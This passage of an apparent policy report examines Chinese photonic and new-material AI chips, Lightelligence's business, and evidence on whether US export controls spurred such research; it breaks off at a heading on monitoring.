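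This job suits photonic chips unusually well because the couplings all fit on the chip and stay fixed throughout, and each input is a single bit. It avoids the awkward parts of running a language model, such as fetching and changing weights.

Accounts of PACE's speed differ. Dumé reports that it solves an Ising problem 500 times faster than the best GPU-based systems. In the Scimex press summary *Computer chips that process at the speed of light*, the 500-fold figure instead compares PACE's delay with that of small circuits or single photonic components. Liu and colleagues, who work for the company, put the advantage over commercial GPUs at about a hundredfold, the safest figure to use. PACE does at most about 4 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, each with a one-bit input. An H100 does more than 100 times as many with 16-bit numbers.

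Lightmatter's processor is much closer to a general AI chip. It has run ResNet, an image-recognition network, and BERT, a 2018 language model. It has also played Atari games and produced text with a tiny model trained on Shakespeare. On a standard test of sorting small images into ten categories, it kept 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining. Even the large version of BERT has only about 340 million weights, roughly 1/2,000 as many as V3.

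The processor reaches that accuracy by grouping numbers into blocks and scaling each block by its largest value, so even a block of small numbers fills the range that the analog circuits can handle. An amplifier boosts the result before the converter reads it, and a digital circuit then divides by the same factor. The boost lifts small signals above the converter's rounding error but can cut off the largest ones.

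Lightmatter's photonic processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. Its four cores together do 65,536 multiply-accumulates per pass, which implies about a billion passes a second. An H100 does about eight times as many 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second. The photonic processor uses roughly 1.2 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, compared with 1.4 for the H100 at full power. Each optical core does about a thirteenth as much 16-bit arithmetic per unit of area as the H100.

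Lightmatter's package also contains 50 billion transistors, against 80 billion in an H100, in control chips made on a 12-nanometre process, which counts as advanced under US rules. A Chinese company that copied the design would have to make the electronics in an advanced domestic factory or settle for a slower version built on older technology. PACE's 28-nanometre electronics are easier for China to make, but PACE does much simpler arithmetic.

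Most other photonic processors in the research literature are far smaller than Lightmatter's. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one built in Heidelberg, with nine inputs and three outputs, that was used on handwritten digits and small colour images. *LightIN* (2026) describes a programmable optical chip that multiplies by 4 × 4 matrices and recognises an image in 260 picoseconds.

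### Chinese work since late 2025

LightGen, from a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, drew the most attention. *Introducing LightGen, a chip for ultra-fast, ultra-efficient generative AI* (AAAS, 2025) describes it as the first all-optical chip for advanced generative AI, orders of magnitude faster and more energy-efficient than electronic hardware. Keeping the signal as light avoids repeated conversions between light and electronic signals. But LightGen, like ACCEL, works on images, and generating text with a large model raises problems of memory and changing tables that an image chip can mostly avoid.

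Lightelligence followed PACE in March 2025 with PACE 2, a plug-in card with a 128 × 128 table. Its next chip, PACE 3, has a 256 × 256 table, according to the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times. If PACE 3 also makes a billion passes a second, it will do as much arithmetic as Lightmatter's 2025 processor, or an eighth as much as an H100. Lightelligence designed PACE 3 to run large language models. By August 2026 the optical part had come back from the factory, but the company had not yet tested the whole system.

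In June 2026 Lightelligence and Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems. Jiang's *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* reports that it will study chip architectures, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, called optical computing an important route to more computing power. The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026) reports that he also said the field had "fundamental scientific challenges" to overcome and lacked mature software and algorithms that could use the hardware efficiently.

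Photonic chips have a software problem like that of Huawei's Ascend chips, but it is worse because a photonic chip also needs a compiler that decides which steps to do with light, and models that tolerate its errors.

China has also invested in manufacturing. In June 2025 CHIPX, a photonics centre of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, completed a production line for chips of thin-film lithium niobate, the crystal whose optical components are millimetres long. *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, a comment from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, puts the line's capacity at 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, more than similar lines in Europe. It describes the line as still a research line. The line uses older types of tools, which China has in plenty.

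By a rough calculation, such a line could supply little AI computing. A six-inch wafer has room for about 40 chips the size of one Lightmatter core. If every wafer carried such cores and all of them worked, a year's output would do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 16,000 H100s, a percent or two of what Huawei's 2026 chips provide. Lithium niobate components are long, so the real total would probably be lower. The material's main commercial use is in modulators for fibre-optic communication, so much of the line's output may carry data rather than compute.

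### What Lightelligence sells

Lightelligence's shares rose as much as 408% on their first day of trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange in April 2026, according to China Daily's *Optical computing firm Lightelligence jumps 400% in HK debut* (2026). Investors like optical computing, but the company earns most of its money from links between electronic chips. The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from Lightelligence's draft prospectus and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published under its Chinese legal name, Shanghai Xizhi Technology.

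| Revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical interconnects | 0 | 47.0 | 84.3 | 60.7 |
| Optical computing | 38.2 | 13.2 | 22.1 | 19.1 |
| Total | 38.2 | 60.2 | 106.4 | 79.8 |

Of the 106.4 million yuan (about $15.5 million) in 2025 revenue, 75.6 million came from products that connect GPUs within a single tightly linked system. Most of the optical computing revenue in 2023 came from development work for customers, so sales of optical processors have grown from almost nothing, but they remain very small. The PACE cards brought in 16.2 million yuan in 2025, a little over $2 million.

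The optical link business is growing because copper wires carry data quickly only over short distances. Lightelligence sells fibre connections for groups of GPUs and a switch that redirects light without converting it to electricity and back. It next wants to move the optical parts from plug-in modules to positions beside the processor, and eventually into the same package. Even in optical links, it is a small competitor in China. Huawei had 98.4% of the market for optical links within AI systems in 2025 and Lightelligence had 1.4%, according to Caixin's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

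The prospectus describes the optical computing cards as a complement to GPUs. The GPU handles general computing, control and nonlinear steps, while the card takes over some of the matrix multiplication. Early buyers have mostly been companies, universities and research institutes that want to try the technology. Lightelligence names immature software, manufacturing yield and cautious customers as the main obstacles for PACE 3. The company's own office was the first place to use a machine built around PACE 2. The machine runs access control for several hundred employees.

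The company used leading contract chipmakers until the American rules of late 2024 led it to move its later projects to Chinese factories. It reports no serious harm from the change, and its directors believe its present business needs no American licence.

Lightmatter has made a similar commercial choice without facing an embargo. Harris began his account of the photonic processor by saying that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips, and that the company is fully committed to solving it.

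Lightelligence expects interconnects to provide the great majority of its revenue until at least 2027, when customers should receive engineering samples of PACE 3. In the prospectus, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimates that optical chips made up less than 0.5% of China's market for AI inference chips in 2025 and forecasts a 20% share by 2040. Lightelligence expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035.

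## Transistors made from new materials

While some researchers use photonic or analog chips to change how a computer multiplies, others keep digital arithmetic and replace the silicon in the transistors. This second approach appeals to Chinese researchers partly because of lithography. China has been unable to import ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines since 2019, as Inside Retail notes, and several Chinese teams hope that carbon nanotubes or sheets a few atoms thick will let them make good chips with older tools.

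### Why a thinner channel helps

A transistor is a switch. Current flows between two electrodes through a strip of semiconductor called the channel, and a third electrode, the gate, turns the current on and off from across a thin insulating layer. When engineers shorten the channel, the gate loses some control over it, and current leaks while the switch is off. They can restore control by making the channel thinner, so that no part of it is far from the gate.

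In silicon thinner than about 4 nanometres, electrons scatter off the surfaces so often that they slow down sharply, according to *Post-Moore two-dimensional integrated electronics for angstrom-nodes*, a review from Peking University (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), a sheet of molybdenum atoms between two sheets of sulphur, is naturally about 0.6 nanometres thick. It has no broken chemical bonds on its surface to trap electrons, and it leaks less current than silicon when the transistor is off.

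Carbon nanotubes are cylinders one or two nanometres across that electrons pass through easily. *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018) estimates that they could bring a tenfold improvement in energy-delay product, the energy of an operation multiplied by the time it takes. That could mean using roughly a third of the energy and running three times as fast. Peking University reported in 2023 that its aligned-nanotube transistors outperformed silicon transistors of the 10-nanometre node.

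A third candidate is bismuth oxyselenide. In February 2025 another Peking University team described a transistor whose gate completely surrounds a channel of this material. Shen and colleagues report that it carries a strong current at only 0.5 volts. Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so a transistor running at 0.5 volts uses about half as much as one at silicon's usual 0.7 or so, if nothing else changes. Engineers Ireland relayed the claim that it is 40% faster and uses 10% less energy than a rival silicon chip, but the comparison was between transistors, since nobody had built a bismuth processor. Hailin Peng, the chemist who led the work, called it "changing lanes", according to Live Science's *China's '2D' chip could soon be used to make silicon-free chips*.

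### How far better transistors replace fine lithography

A transistor that switches better doesn't necessarily take up less room. The number of multipliers on a chip depends on how closely its transistors are packed, and close packing still requires tools that can make fine patterns. The tightest MoS₂ transistors in Shen and colleagues' review repeat every 39 nanometres, compared with 48 nanometres for TSMC's experimental stacked silicon transistors.

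New materials could still help a country with older tools, partly by getting more out of large transistors. In *A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated an 8-bit nanotube processor made at 180 nanometres, a process from the late 1990s. They estimated a clock speed of 850 megahertz and an energy use of one picojoule per operation. An H100 uses about 0.35 picojoules per 8-bit operation, if a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, as it usually does. Coming within a factor of three on such an old process would be impressive, but a 180-nanometre chip of normal size would hold very few multipliers.

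Stacking transistors in layers is the more promising way round the lithography limit. SMIC's best process is about half as dense as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses, so two layers would match its density. Silicon is hard to stack because making a second layer takes high temperatures that damage the first. Layers of atom-thin materials can be made below 400°C, and one team has already stacked ten layers of MoS₂ circuits. But a defect in either layer can ruin a two-layer chip, so if 60% of single layers work, only 36% of two-layer chips will, unless the maker can test the layers before joining them.

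Huawei claims that LogicFolding, its method of stacking silicon, will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 without extreme-ultraviolet lithography (Stan, 2026, *Huawei's 'chip queen' unveils Tau Scaling Law*).

### Contacts, insulators and wafers

Getting current from a metal wire into an atom-thin channel is difficult because the metal disturbs the sheet beneath it, creating an energy barrier at the junction. As the channel gets shorter, the contacts account for a larger share of the total resistance. Researchers have cut contact resistance to around 40 ohm-micrometres using antimony, yttrium, or a layer of tin disulfide. Shen and colleagues want a resistance of less than 50 ohm-micrometres that stays stable for more than 10,000 hours, whereas the antimony contacts have passed a 24-hour test at 125°C.

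The insulator under the gate has the opposite problem. It does not stick to an atom-thin sheet, which has no broken bonds for it to attach to, so it grows in islands. Laboratories either lay down a seed layer one molecule thick first, or make the insulator elsewhere and transfer it. Bismuth oxyselenide avoids the problem because its surface oxidises into a good insulator, much as silicon's does.

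Growing the sheets over a whole wafer is also hard. Teams have grown single crystals of several of these materials on six-inch sapphire wafers, but they usually have to peel the sheet off and place it on silicon. One of the better MoS₂ crystals has 2.9 trillion defects per square centimetre. A channel 30 nanometres long and wide would contain about 26 of them, give or take five, so neighbouring transistors would behave slightly differently.

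Nanotube transistors vary too, because some may contain more tubes than others. Some tubes also conduct like a metal and never switch off. Si and colleagues purified their nanotubes until 99.9999% were semiconducting. At that purity, a chip with 80 billion transistors and, say, ten tubes in each would still have 800,000 tubes that never switch off.

### What laboratories have built

| Chip | Material | Transistors | Task |
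|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna University of Technology, 2017 | MoS₂ | 115 | Simple programs, one bit at a time |
| Peking University, 2024 | Carbon nanotubes | 3,000 | 2-bit matrix multiplication |
| Fudan University's WUJI, 2025 | MoS₂ | 5,931 | Standard 32-bit instructions |
| MAGIC-1000, 2026 | MoS₂ | More than 1,400 | Eight instructions on 4-bit numbers |
| Nvidia H100, 2022 | Silicon | 80 billion | Training and running frontier models |

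*A microprocessor based on a two-dimensional semiconductor* (Wachter, Polyushkin and colleagues, 2017) describes the Vienna chip, which kept its program in external memory. Only a few percent of the chips fully worked, though 80% of parts such as the arithmetic unit did. *The Roadmap of 2D Materials and Devices Toward Chips* attributes the failures to differences between transistors, especially in the voltage at which they switch on.

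Peking University designed its nanotube chip for AI. It has nine small processing units in a three-by-three grid that pass numbers to their neighbours, so the chip rarely has to access memory, according to Electronics For You. It recognised handwritten digits with up to 88% accuracy on 295 microwatts. Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* attributes a trillion operations per watt to the chip, but that figure comes from a simulation of a larger 8-bit version.

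WUJI is the most complete computer of the group. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors*, published in Nature in April 2025, reports that it runs the standard 32-bit instructions of RISC-V, an open design that any company may use. It runs at one kilohertz, about a million times slower than a commercial processor, and needs 4 volts. It draws 0.43 milliwatts, or 0.43 microjoules per clock cycle, which is enough energy for an H100 to do about 600,000 8-bit multiply-accumulates. The material itself can switch much faster, since another group's small MoS₂ test circuit has oscillated at 2.65 gigahertz.

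Yield, the share of circuits that work, best shows how far WUJI is from an AI chip. The Fudan team reported a 99.8% yield for its inverters, the simplest logic circuits. But only 71% of its 8-bit registers and 7% of its 64-bit registers worked, according to Gerstl's *Researchers Develop Atomically Thin 32-Bit RISC Processor*. The register figures are consistent, because a 64-bit register is like eight 8-bit registers side by side, and if each works 71% of the time, all eight work 0.71⁸ of the time, or 6.5%. By the same arithmetic, for half of all chips with 80 billion transistors to be flawless, no more than about one transistor in 100 billion could fail. WUJI's inverters imply a failure rate nearer one in 1,000. Commercial chips include spare parts, which relaxes the requirement, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

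Fudan has used the same process for a reprogrammable logic chip of about 4,000 transistors, according to Compound Semiconductor's *2D MoS₂ FPGA integrates 4000 FETs*. The team thinks the chip's resistance to radiation could be useful.

### What 2026 added

MAGIC-1000 has fewer transistors than WUJI, but Electronics For You's *2D Chip Opens New Path for Computing* gives its density as 9,336 transistors per square millimetre, nearly 60 times WUJI's. SMIC's best silicon is about 12,000 times denser than MAGIC-1000. Nanjing University and Suzhou Laboratory built the chip with Huawei, so China's leading AI chip company has at least a research interest in the material. The team next aims to go from thousands of transistors to millions.

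In July the Shanghai company Yuanjiwei, whose chairman Bao Wenzhong was one of the leaders of the WUJI project, opened what it calls the first pilot line for atom-thin semiconductors on eight-inch wafers. *China's Yuanjiwei Eyes 5nm-Equivalent Chips Without EUV by 2029* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that the company hopes to match a 90-nanometre silicon process by the end of 2026 and a 5-nanometre one by 2029. Silicon manufacturers took about 16 years to make the same progress. "Equivalent" can refer to speed, power or density, and a process can match silicon on one of these but fall far short on the others. *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026) describes the line as part of China's effort to find alternatives to the equipment it cannot buy. Even if the company meets its target on every measure, it would only match the 5-nanometre silicon that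 SMIC may be making by the end of the decade anyway.

Memory may reach the market sooner. Another Fudan group reported in July that a flash cell made from atom-thin material could store a bit as a single electron at room temperature, according to 复旦大学's *触达理论极限！复旦量子闪存技术登Science* (2026), the university's own announcement. The electron shifts the cell's voltage by 0.5 volts, compared with a 0.055-volt shift that lasted five seconds in a silicon cell from 1997. The group had earlier built a working flash chip from such material on top of ordinary silicon circuits, and 94% of the chip's cells worked. The group plans to have products within one to three years. Memory chips tolerate faults much better than processors because they can skip bad cells. It remains to be shown whether dense flash could also supply data to an AI chip fast enough to ease China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

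### Work outside China

American researchers led on nanotubes. In 2019 a group at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, nearly five times as many as the Peking University chip has. The group's leader, Max Shulaker, has also made nanotube transistors in commercial silicon factories, work that *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) cites.

The leader in atom-thin materials is harder to identify. In June 2025, Penn State announced a one-bit computer that runs at 25 kilohertz. It combines two such materials because digital chips need two complementary types of transistor to avoid wasting current while idle, and MoS₂ readily gives only one. Samsung has grown MoS₂ transistors directly on 200-millimetre wafers with 80% of them working, and the Belgian research centre imec has reached almost 97% on a different design. Shen and colleagues list 15 of the best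 individual transistors, 11 of them from mainland China or Hong Kong, though as Chinese reviewers, they may know Chinese work best. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Lab-to-Market Translation of 2D Semiconductors for Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the company Pristine, which prints thin layers across full-size wafers.

TSMC, which can buy every lithography machine it wants, is also working on MoS₂. In August 2026 it and a Taiwanese university announced a transistor with a channel one layer thick. The industry expects to adopt the material at about 0.7 nanometres, well beyond today's processes, according to IT之家's *有助于突破摩尔定律极限，台积电等研发出单层二硫化钼MoS2顶栅极晶体管* (2026). TSMC would therefore use MoS₂ together with the finest lithography, whereas Yuanjiwei hopes to use it instead. ASML and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research are developing equipment for MoS₂, so a Chinese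 manufacturer that wanted the best machines could run into export controls again.

### Still digital, still countable

If Yuanjiwei or Peking University succeeded, China could make better AI chips than the embargo on lithography tools was meant to allow. That would weaken denial, but it would do little to hide the chips from anyone who could inspect them. The formula for total processing performance does not mention silicon. A chip with a million multipliers that each perform a billion 8-bit multiply-accumulates a second does 1,000 trillion a second and scores 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000, the same as an H100, whatever its transistors are made of. (Whether a rule covers the chip also depends on the rule's legal definition of a controlled chip.)

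Such chips could also run ordinary software. WUJI already uses a standard instruction set, and a MoS₂ version of Huawei's Ascend could in principle run the same programs as the silicon one. Once factories can make these chips, they would be easier to adopt than photonic or analog processors because developers would not have to adapt their neural networks to noise or fixed weights.

Transistors made from new materials could make it harder to monitor data centres by their power use, because efficient data centres draw less power. If nanotubes cut the energy of arithmetic to about a third, and arithmetic uses half of a system's energy, a cluster that now draws 25 megawatts would draw about 17. It would still need a substation and a lot of cooling equipment on the roof.

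## Whether the controls caused the turn to alternative chips

China is investing in alternative hardware, as the Shanghai photonics laboratory and the pilot lines for lithium niobate and atom-thin semiconductors show. Showing that the American controls increased this investment requires estimating what China would have invested without them. Whether the investment is large enough to matter depends on how it compares with China's spending on conventional digital chips.

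### What planners, economists and founders say

China's five-year plans set funding priorities for ministries and provinces. The 14th plan, for 2021 to 2025, called for national laboratories in photonics and micro- and nanoelectronics, among other fields, according to a CSIS analysis of photonics. China's legislature adopted the plan in March 2021, 19 months before the October 2022 rule but almost two years after Huawei was added to the Entity List.

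The 15th plan, published in March 2026, has a short passage on chips. In Euclera's English translation, it begins with mature and advanced manufacturing processes, chipmaking equipment, processors and memory, then turns to gallium oxide and diamond, which are used mainly in power electronics. Only the last sentence mentions "computing-storage integration, 3D integration, and photonic-electronic convergence", and those phrases also cover stacked silicon, digital memory placed beside a processor, and optical links between ordinary chips. The passage does not mention brain-inspired chips, carbon nanotubes or atom-thin materials.

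Other parts of the plan, reprinted by the industry newspaper China Electronics News, promise "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software, advanced materials and other fields. They also call for officials to study building very large AI computing clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, does see the effect of the controls in the plan, but she sees it in the measures to pool computing power nationally and get more out of existing chips.

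City funding follows a similar order of priorities. The Shenzhen government's research programme for 2026, *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划*, supports in-memory computing, optical interconnects and new GPU designs under the heading of AI chips, but does not name photonic processors there. Under other headings, it funds next-generation silicon transistors and light sources for extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

Claims that alternative chips will defeat the embargo come mostly from economists and people who make the chips. In March 2023 Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, told a discussion on countering containment that photonic chips could let China "change lanes and overtake", meaning leapfrog a rival by switching technology. She expected a Chinese photonic production line to be ready that year and said the chips were more than 1,000 times as fast as silicon ones. CSIS could not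 establish what had become of the line. Yao Yang, then dean of Peking University's National School of Development, used the same phrase that September and argued that photonic chips would make electronic ones obsolete.

CSIS also points to a February 2023 Politburo session on self-reliance, where the speaker was Gong Qihuang, an optical physicist. CSIS calls this evidence "highly circumstantial".

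Founders and scientists give a more practical reason. The president of Sintone, the Beijing company behind the production line, has said that photonic chips do not need extreme-ultraviolet machines. In 2020, Yichen Shen of Lightelligence said that nobody restricted the technology and that photonics would let 28-nanometre electronics do the work of 7-nanometre chips. Peng Hailin, who led the work on bismuth oxyselenide transistors, called his path "born out of necessity due to current sanctions", according to a South China Morning Post report quoted on Slashdot.

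The reasoning is sound up to a point, but founders and professors depend on investors and ministries, and in China a project that promises to beat sanctions is easier to fund. Their histories also weaken the claim. Shen founded Lightelligence in 2017, and Peng's group published on bismuth oxyselenide as a semiconductor that same year. Sanctions cannot have given them the idea, but may well have brought both of them money and attention.

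### Research that began before October 2022

MERICS dates Beijing's investment in alternative chip materials and designs to the late 2010s, which weakens the case that the October 2022 rule started it. Earlier export controls may still have contributed, since MERICS says one aim of the investment was to get round Western restrictions. Dallas, in *Rethinking Export Controls*, counts more than 800 Chinese organisations that Washington has put on its two main lists of restricted buyers since 1997, over 80% of them since 2018. A comparison that treats 2018 to 2022 as the years before the embargo would therefore miss part of the controls' effect.

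The other explanation is that fitting more transistors onto silicon chips is getting harder for everyone. Hao (2021), a Chinese review of integrated circuits and optoelectronic chips, presents brain-like chips and silicon photonics as part of what follows Moore's law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. A Chinese survey, *Engineering research fronts*, ranked silicon photonic chips for AI among its top ten topics in information and electronic engineering. The 86 core papers it identified had an average publication year of 2019.8, so researchers must have begun most of that work before 2020. Another edition of the survey describes teams in China, the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea exploring in-memory computing.

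Countries that face no embargo are investing in photonics too. MERICS reports that a Belgian start-up, Thema Foundries, is converting the country's last chip factory to make photonic chips, and that the Netherlands is building a pilot line. European governments favour photonics partly because it uses Europe's strengths in lasers and materials. China has a similar reason because it makes a lot of fibre-optic equipment.

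The limits of silicon affect laboratories everywhere, but the embargo mainly affects China, so if the embargo matters, Chinese research should have turned toward alternative chips faster than research elsewhere.

### What counts of papers can show

*The state of global chip research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), is the broadest public count of chip research. It found about 475,000 articles on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023.

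| Share of articles with authors from | All chip articles | Most-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|
| China | 34% | 50% |
| Europe | 18% | 17% |
| United States | 15% | 22% |

The whole field grew by only 8% over the period. Most of the recent growth came from China and India, while output from most other countries shrank. China's lead is probably larger than the table suggests, because ETO leaves out articles without an English title or abstract. It also leaves out patents and internal research by companies, which do much of the work on chips.

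These figures show that China does a great deal of chip research, but they cover all chips, and ETO does not separate the papers published before October 2022 from those published after. Only about 15 of the 72 months fall after the rule. A paper published in early 2023 usually reports experiments from 2021 or 2022, so at most the last few months of the data could show a response to it.

ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research* draws on nearly 86,000 clusters of papers that often cite each other. Of these, 517 were growing quickly and had at least 1,000 new articles in five years, and 28 of the 517 contained a lot of chip research. Many of the 28 dealt with successors to conventional silicon, including neuromorphic computing and photonics. ETO connects them with worries in industry and universities about the limits of ordinary chips. ETO does not break the clusters down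 by country and year, and it notes that much photonics research concerns communication.

A before-and-after count would also be hard to interpret because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the American rule, and demand for AI chips then rose around the world. Chinese papers on photonic computing could have doubled after 2022 because of that demand alone.

Patent data can also mislead. Researchers have often studied Chinese patents through international families, in which an inventor files the same invention in several countries, but *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) calculates that those families cover only 1% of the patents filed in China. A simple count of domestic filings would be unreliable too, because many of China's millions of patents are worth little.

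### What the controls did to Chinese firms' research

Economists have measured the effect of American restrictions on Chinese research more carefully, though for earlier restrictions and for research in general.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 rule that limited sales to China of goods with military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 product categories and dropped 18 after a review. The study compares changes after 2007 in Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with changes in those that had imported only the dropped ones (a difference-in-differences design). Among companies that lost access, imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the other group. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%.

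The Chinese suppliers of those companies responded even more strongly in one respect, increasing their patents in the restricted technologies by 361%, while their other patents did not change significantly. The base was tiny, so the increase amounts to 0.07 extra patents per supplier a year, or about 90 a year across the 1,321 suppliers in the affected group.

These results are the best evidence that controls stimulate Chinese research, but they have weaknesses. The rise in research spending is not statistically significant when Liu and colleagues compare only closely matched companies. They identified suppliers from 2014 tax records and assumed that the same firms had supplied the same customers years earlier. BIS also chose which products to restrict by their military value, and Beijing, which had launched a large programme for home-grown technology in 2006, may already have been supporting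 the same products.

The Entity List seems to have had a different effect. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared firms that the United States listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent histories. Listed firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when adjusted for quality using citations. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, while patenting by the other listed firms held steady or rose. Chinese firms patented modestly more in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields and less in fields that use technology from them.

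The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The 2007 rule took away products, which a company can try to replace, while being on the Entity List also drives away research partners. Both studies found more patenting among domestic upstream firms, which make the kinds of products the embargo withholds, and this is how near substitutes come about. Listed firms may also file fewer patents to hide their work, much as Chinese supercomputing centres stopped entering international rankings.

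*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, another study of the entity lists, found that restrictions raised Chinese firms' research spending relative to their size by 16.58% in the following year but had little or even a negative effect on what they invented. Some of the extra spending came through government subsidies, so it was partly the Chinese state's reaction and not the companies' own. A Chinese study covered in the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields* found that the effect varied widely between industries and was weaker in new materials than in some other fields. But "new materials" is a broad category in Chinese statistics, and transistors are a very small part of it.

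Restrictions could even hold back alternative chips. In *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked monthly patent applications between China and other countries in 39,076 narrow fields from 2015 to 2020, and used a statistical method to group the fields by how they reacted to the dispute that began in 2017. The average effect was insignificant, but cross-border applications fell sharply in some fields. These fields tended to rely heavily on basic science, and China had nearly caught up with the United States in them. Photonic and atom-thin chips appear to fit that description. If so, friction with the United States may have raised Chinese funding for these chips while cutting researchers off from foreign ideas and partners, and the net effect could be positive or negative.

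None of these studies separates photonic, analog or new-material chips from conventional ones, and all of them examine restrictions that came before October 2022. Dallas argues that controls can redirect Chinese innovation as well as prompt companies to catch up. He bases this on how technology companies cooperate and does not measure how much innovation has been redirected.

### Where the money goes

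The controls have had a much clearer effect on conventional chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Beijing had subsidised domestic chipmaking equipment since 2014, but Chinese tools held only 10–15% of the home market before the controls tightened. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Chinese chipmakers had preferred foreign tools until they feared losing them, and the embargo gave domestic toolmakers the customers that subsidies had failed to bring. Government pressure to buy Chinese also grew over these years and may explain some of the rise. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Michigan Public (2025) that he doubted sales of American chips would weaken the push to buy Chinese, which he sees as a long-term priority of the Chinese government.

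The sums for conventional hardware are enormous.

| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public support for the chip industry since 2014, estimated | $150 billion |
| Third state chip fund, May 2024 | $47.5 billion |
| Draft plan for AI data centres, 2026, over five years | $295 billion |
| Lightelligence's sales of optical computing, 2025 | $3 million |

The $150 billion estimate may include part of the 2024 fund, so adding the rows together could count some money twice. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* gives the fund's size.

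Press reports revealed the data-centre plan in June 2026. *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026) puts the amount at about 2 trillion yuan. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that domestic technology would make up 80% of the network. Government debt would provide the core funding, supplemented by bank loans and private capital, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *China planeia avançar com 295 mil milhões para construção de centros* (Pires, 2026). The plan was a draft, and Beijing could still shrink or delay it.

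The plan averages $59 billion a year over five years. If Beijing reserved 1% of it for photonic processors, they would receive $590 million a year, almost 200 times what Lightelligence earned from optical computing in 2025. In practice, the 80% rule mostly guarantees a market for Huawei and other makers of digital chips, because they can deliver within five years, whereas PACE 3 will still be at the sample stage in 2027.

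Sales are a poor measure of research. Universities, cities and private investors spend far more on alternative chips than customers do, and no public total exists. Research is also cheap compared with production, so a few tens of millions of dollars a year can support several good laboratories. Photonic chips can be made with older tools that China already has, so scaling up production should cost less than building an advanced silicon factory. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in a strategic study of photonic-electronic chips, lists gaps that funding has not yet closed, including fragmented production processes, missing design software and too little capacity for large-scale manufacturing. A Chinese decision to spend billions on factories for photonic or analog processors would be a sign that the investment had become large enough to matter, but none of the plans above includes such spending.

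### The comparison that is missing

Nobody can observe a China that faced no embargo, so any estimate of the controls' effect on alternative chips needs a stand-in. The best available one is other countries that also do a lot of chip research but can buy Nvidia chips freely, such as South Korea and Germany. The calculation is the same one that Liu and colleagues used for companies:

effect = (change in China) − (change in the comparison countries)

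In an invented example, the share of chip papers about photonic, analog, neuromorphic and new-material chips rises from 6% in 2017 to 10% in 2025 in China, and from 6% to 9% elsewhere. The embargo would then explain at most one of China's four percentage points, and the ChatGPT boom and the limits of silicon would probably explain most of the rest. Starting the comparison in 2017 keeps the Entity List restrictions of 2018 and 2019 out of the "before" period. ETO's database could supply much of the count if someone sorted its articles by technology, country and year.

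Grant records would be even better evidence, because they show funding decisions years before any paper appears. A list of awards from China's National Natural Science Foundation, with titles, amounts and start dates, would show whether funding for photonic computing jumped after the US added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, jumped after the October 2022 chip controls, or just kept growing. Researchers could also follow individual scientists to see whether those who had worked on ordinary silicon circuits moved to alternative hardware, or whether existing photonics groups just described their work differently in grant applications.

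If scarcity drives the funding, the funding should have slowed after Washington loosened its rules and began allowing H200 sales in January 2026. But Beijing has discouraged companies from buying those chips, so Chinese developers may not have felt much relief, and the November 2026 restrictions on rented computing power soon tightened access again.

These tests work only while Chinese researchers keep publishing. If a photonic or analog processor began to matter for military or frontier AI work, its developers would have reason to stop writing papers about it. A sudden drop in Chinese publications could therefore mean either that the field had failed or that it had started to succeed.

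## What present monitoring would see of such hardware

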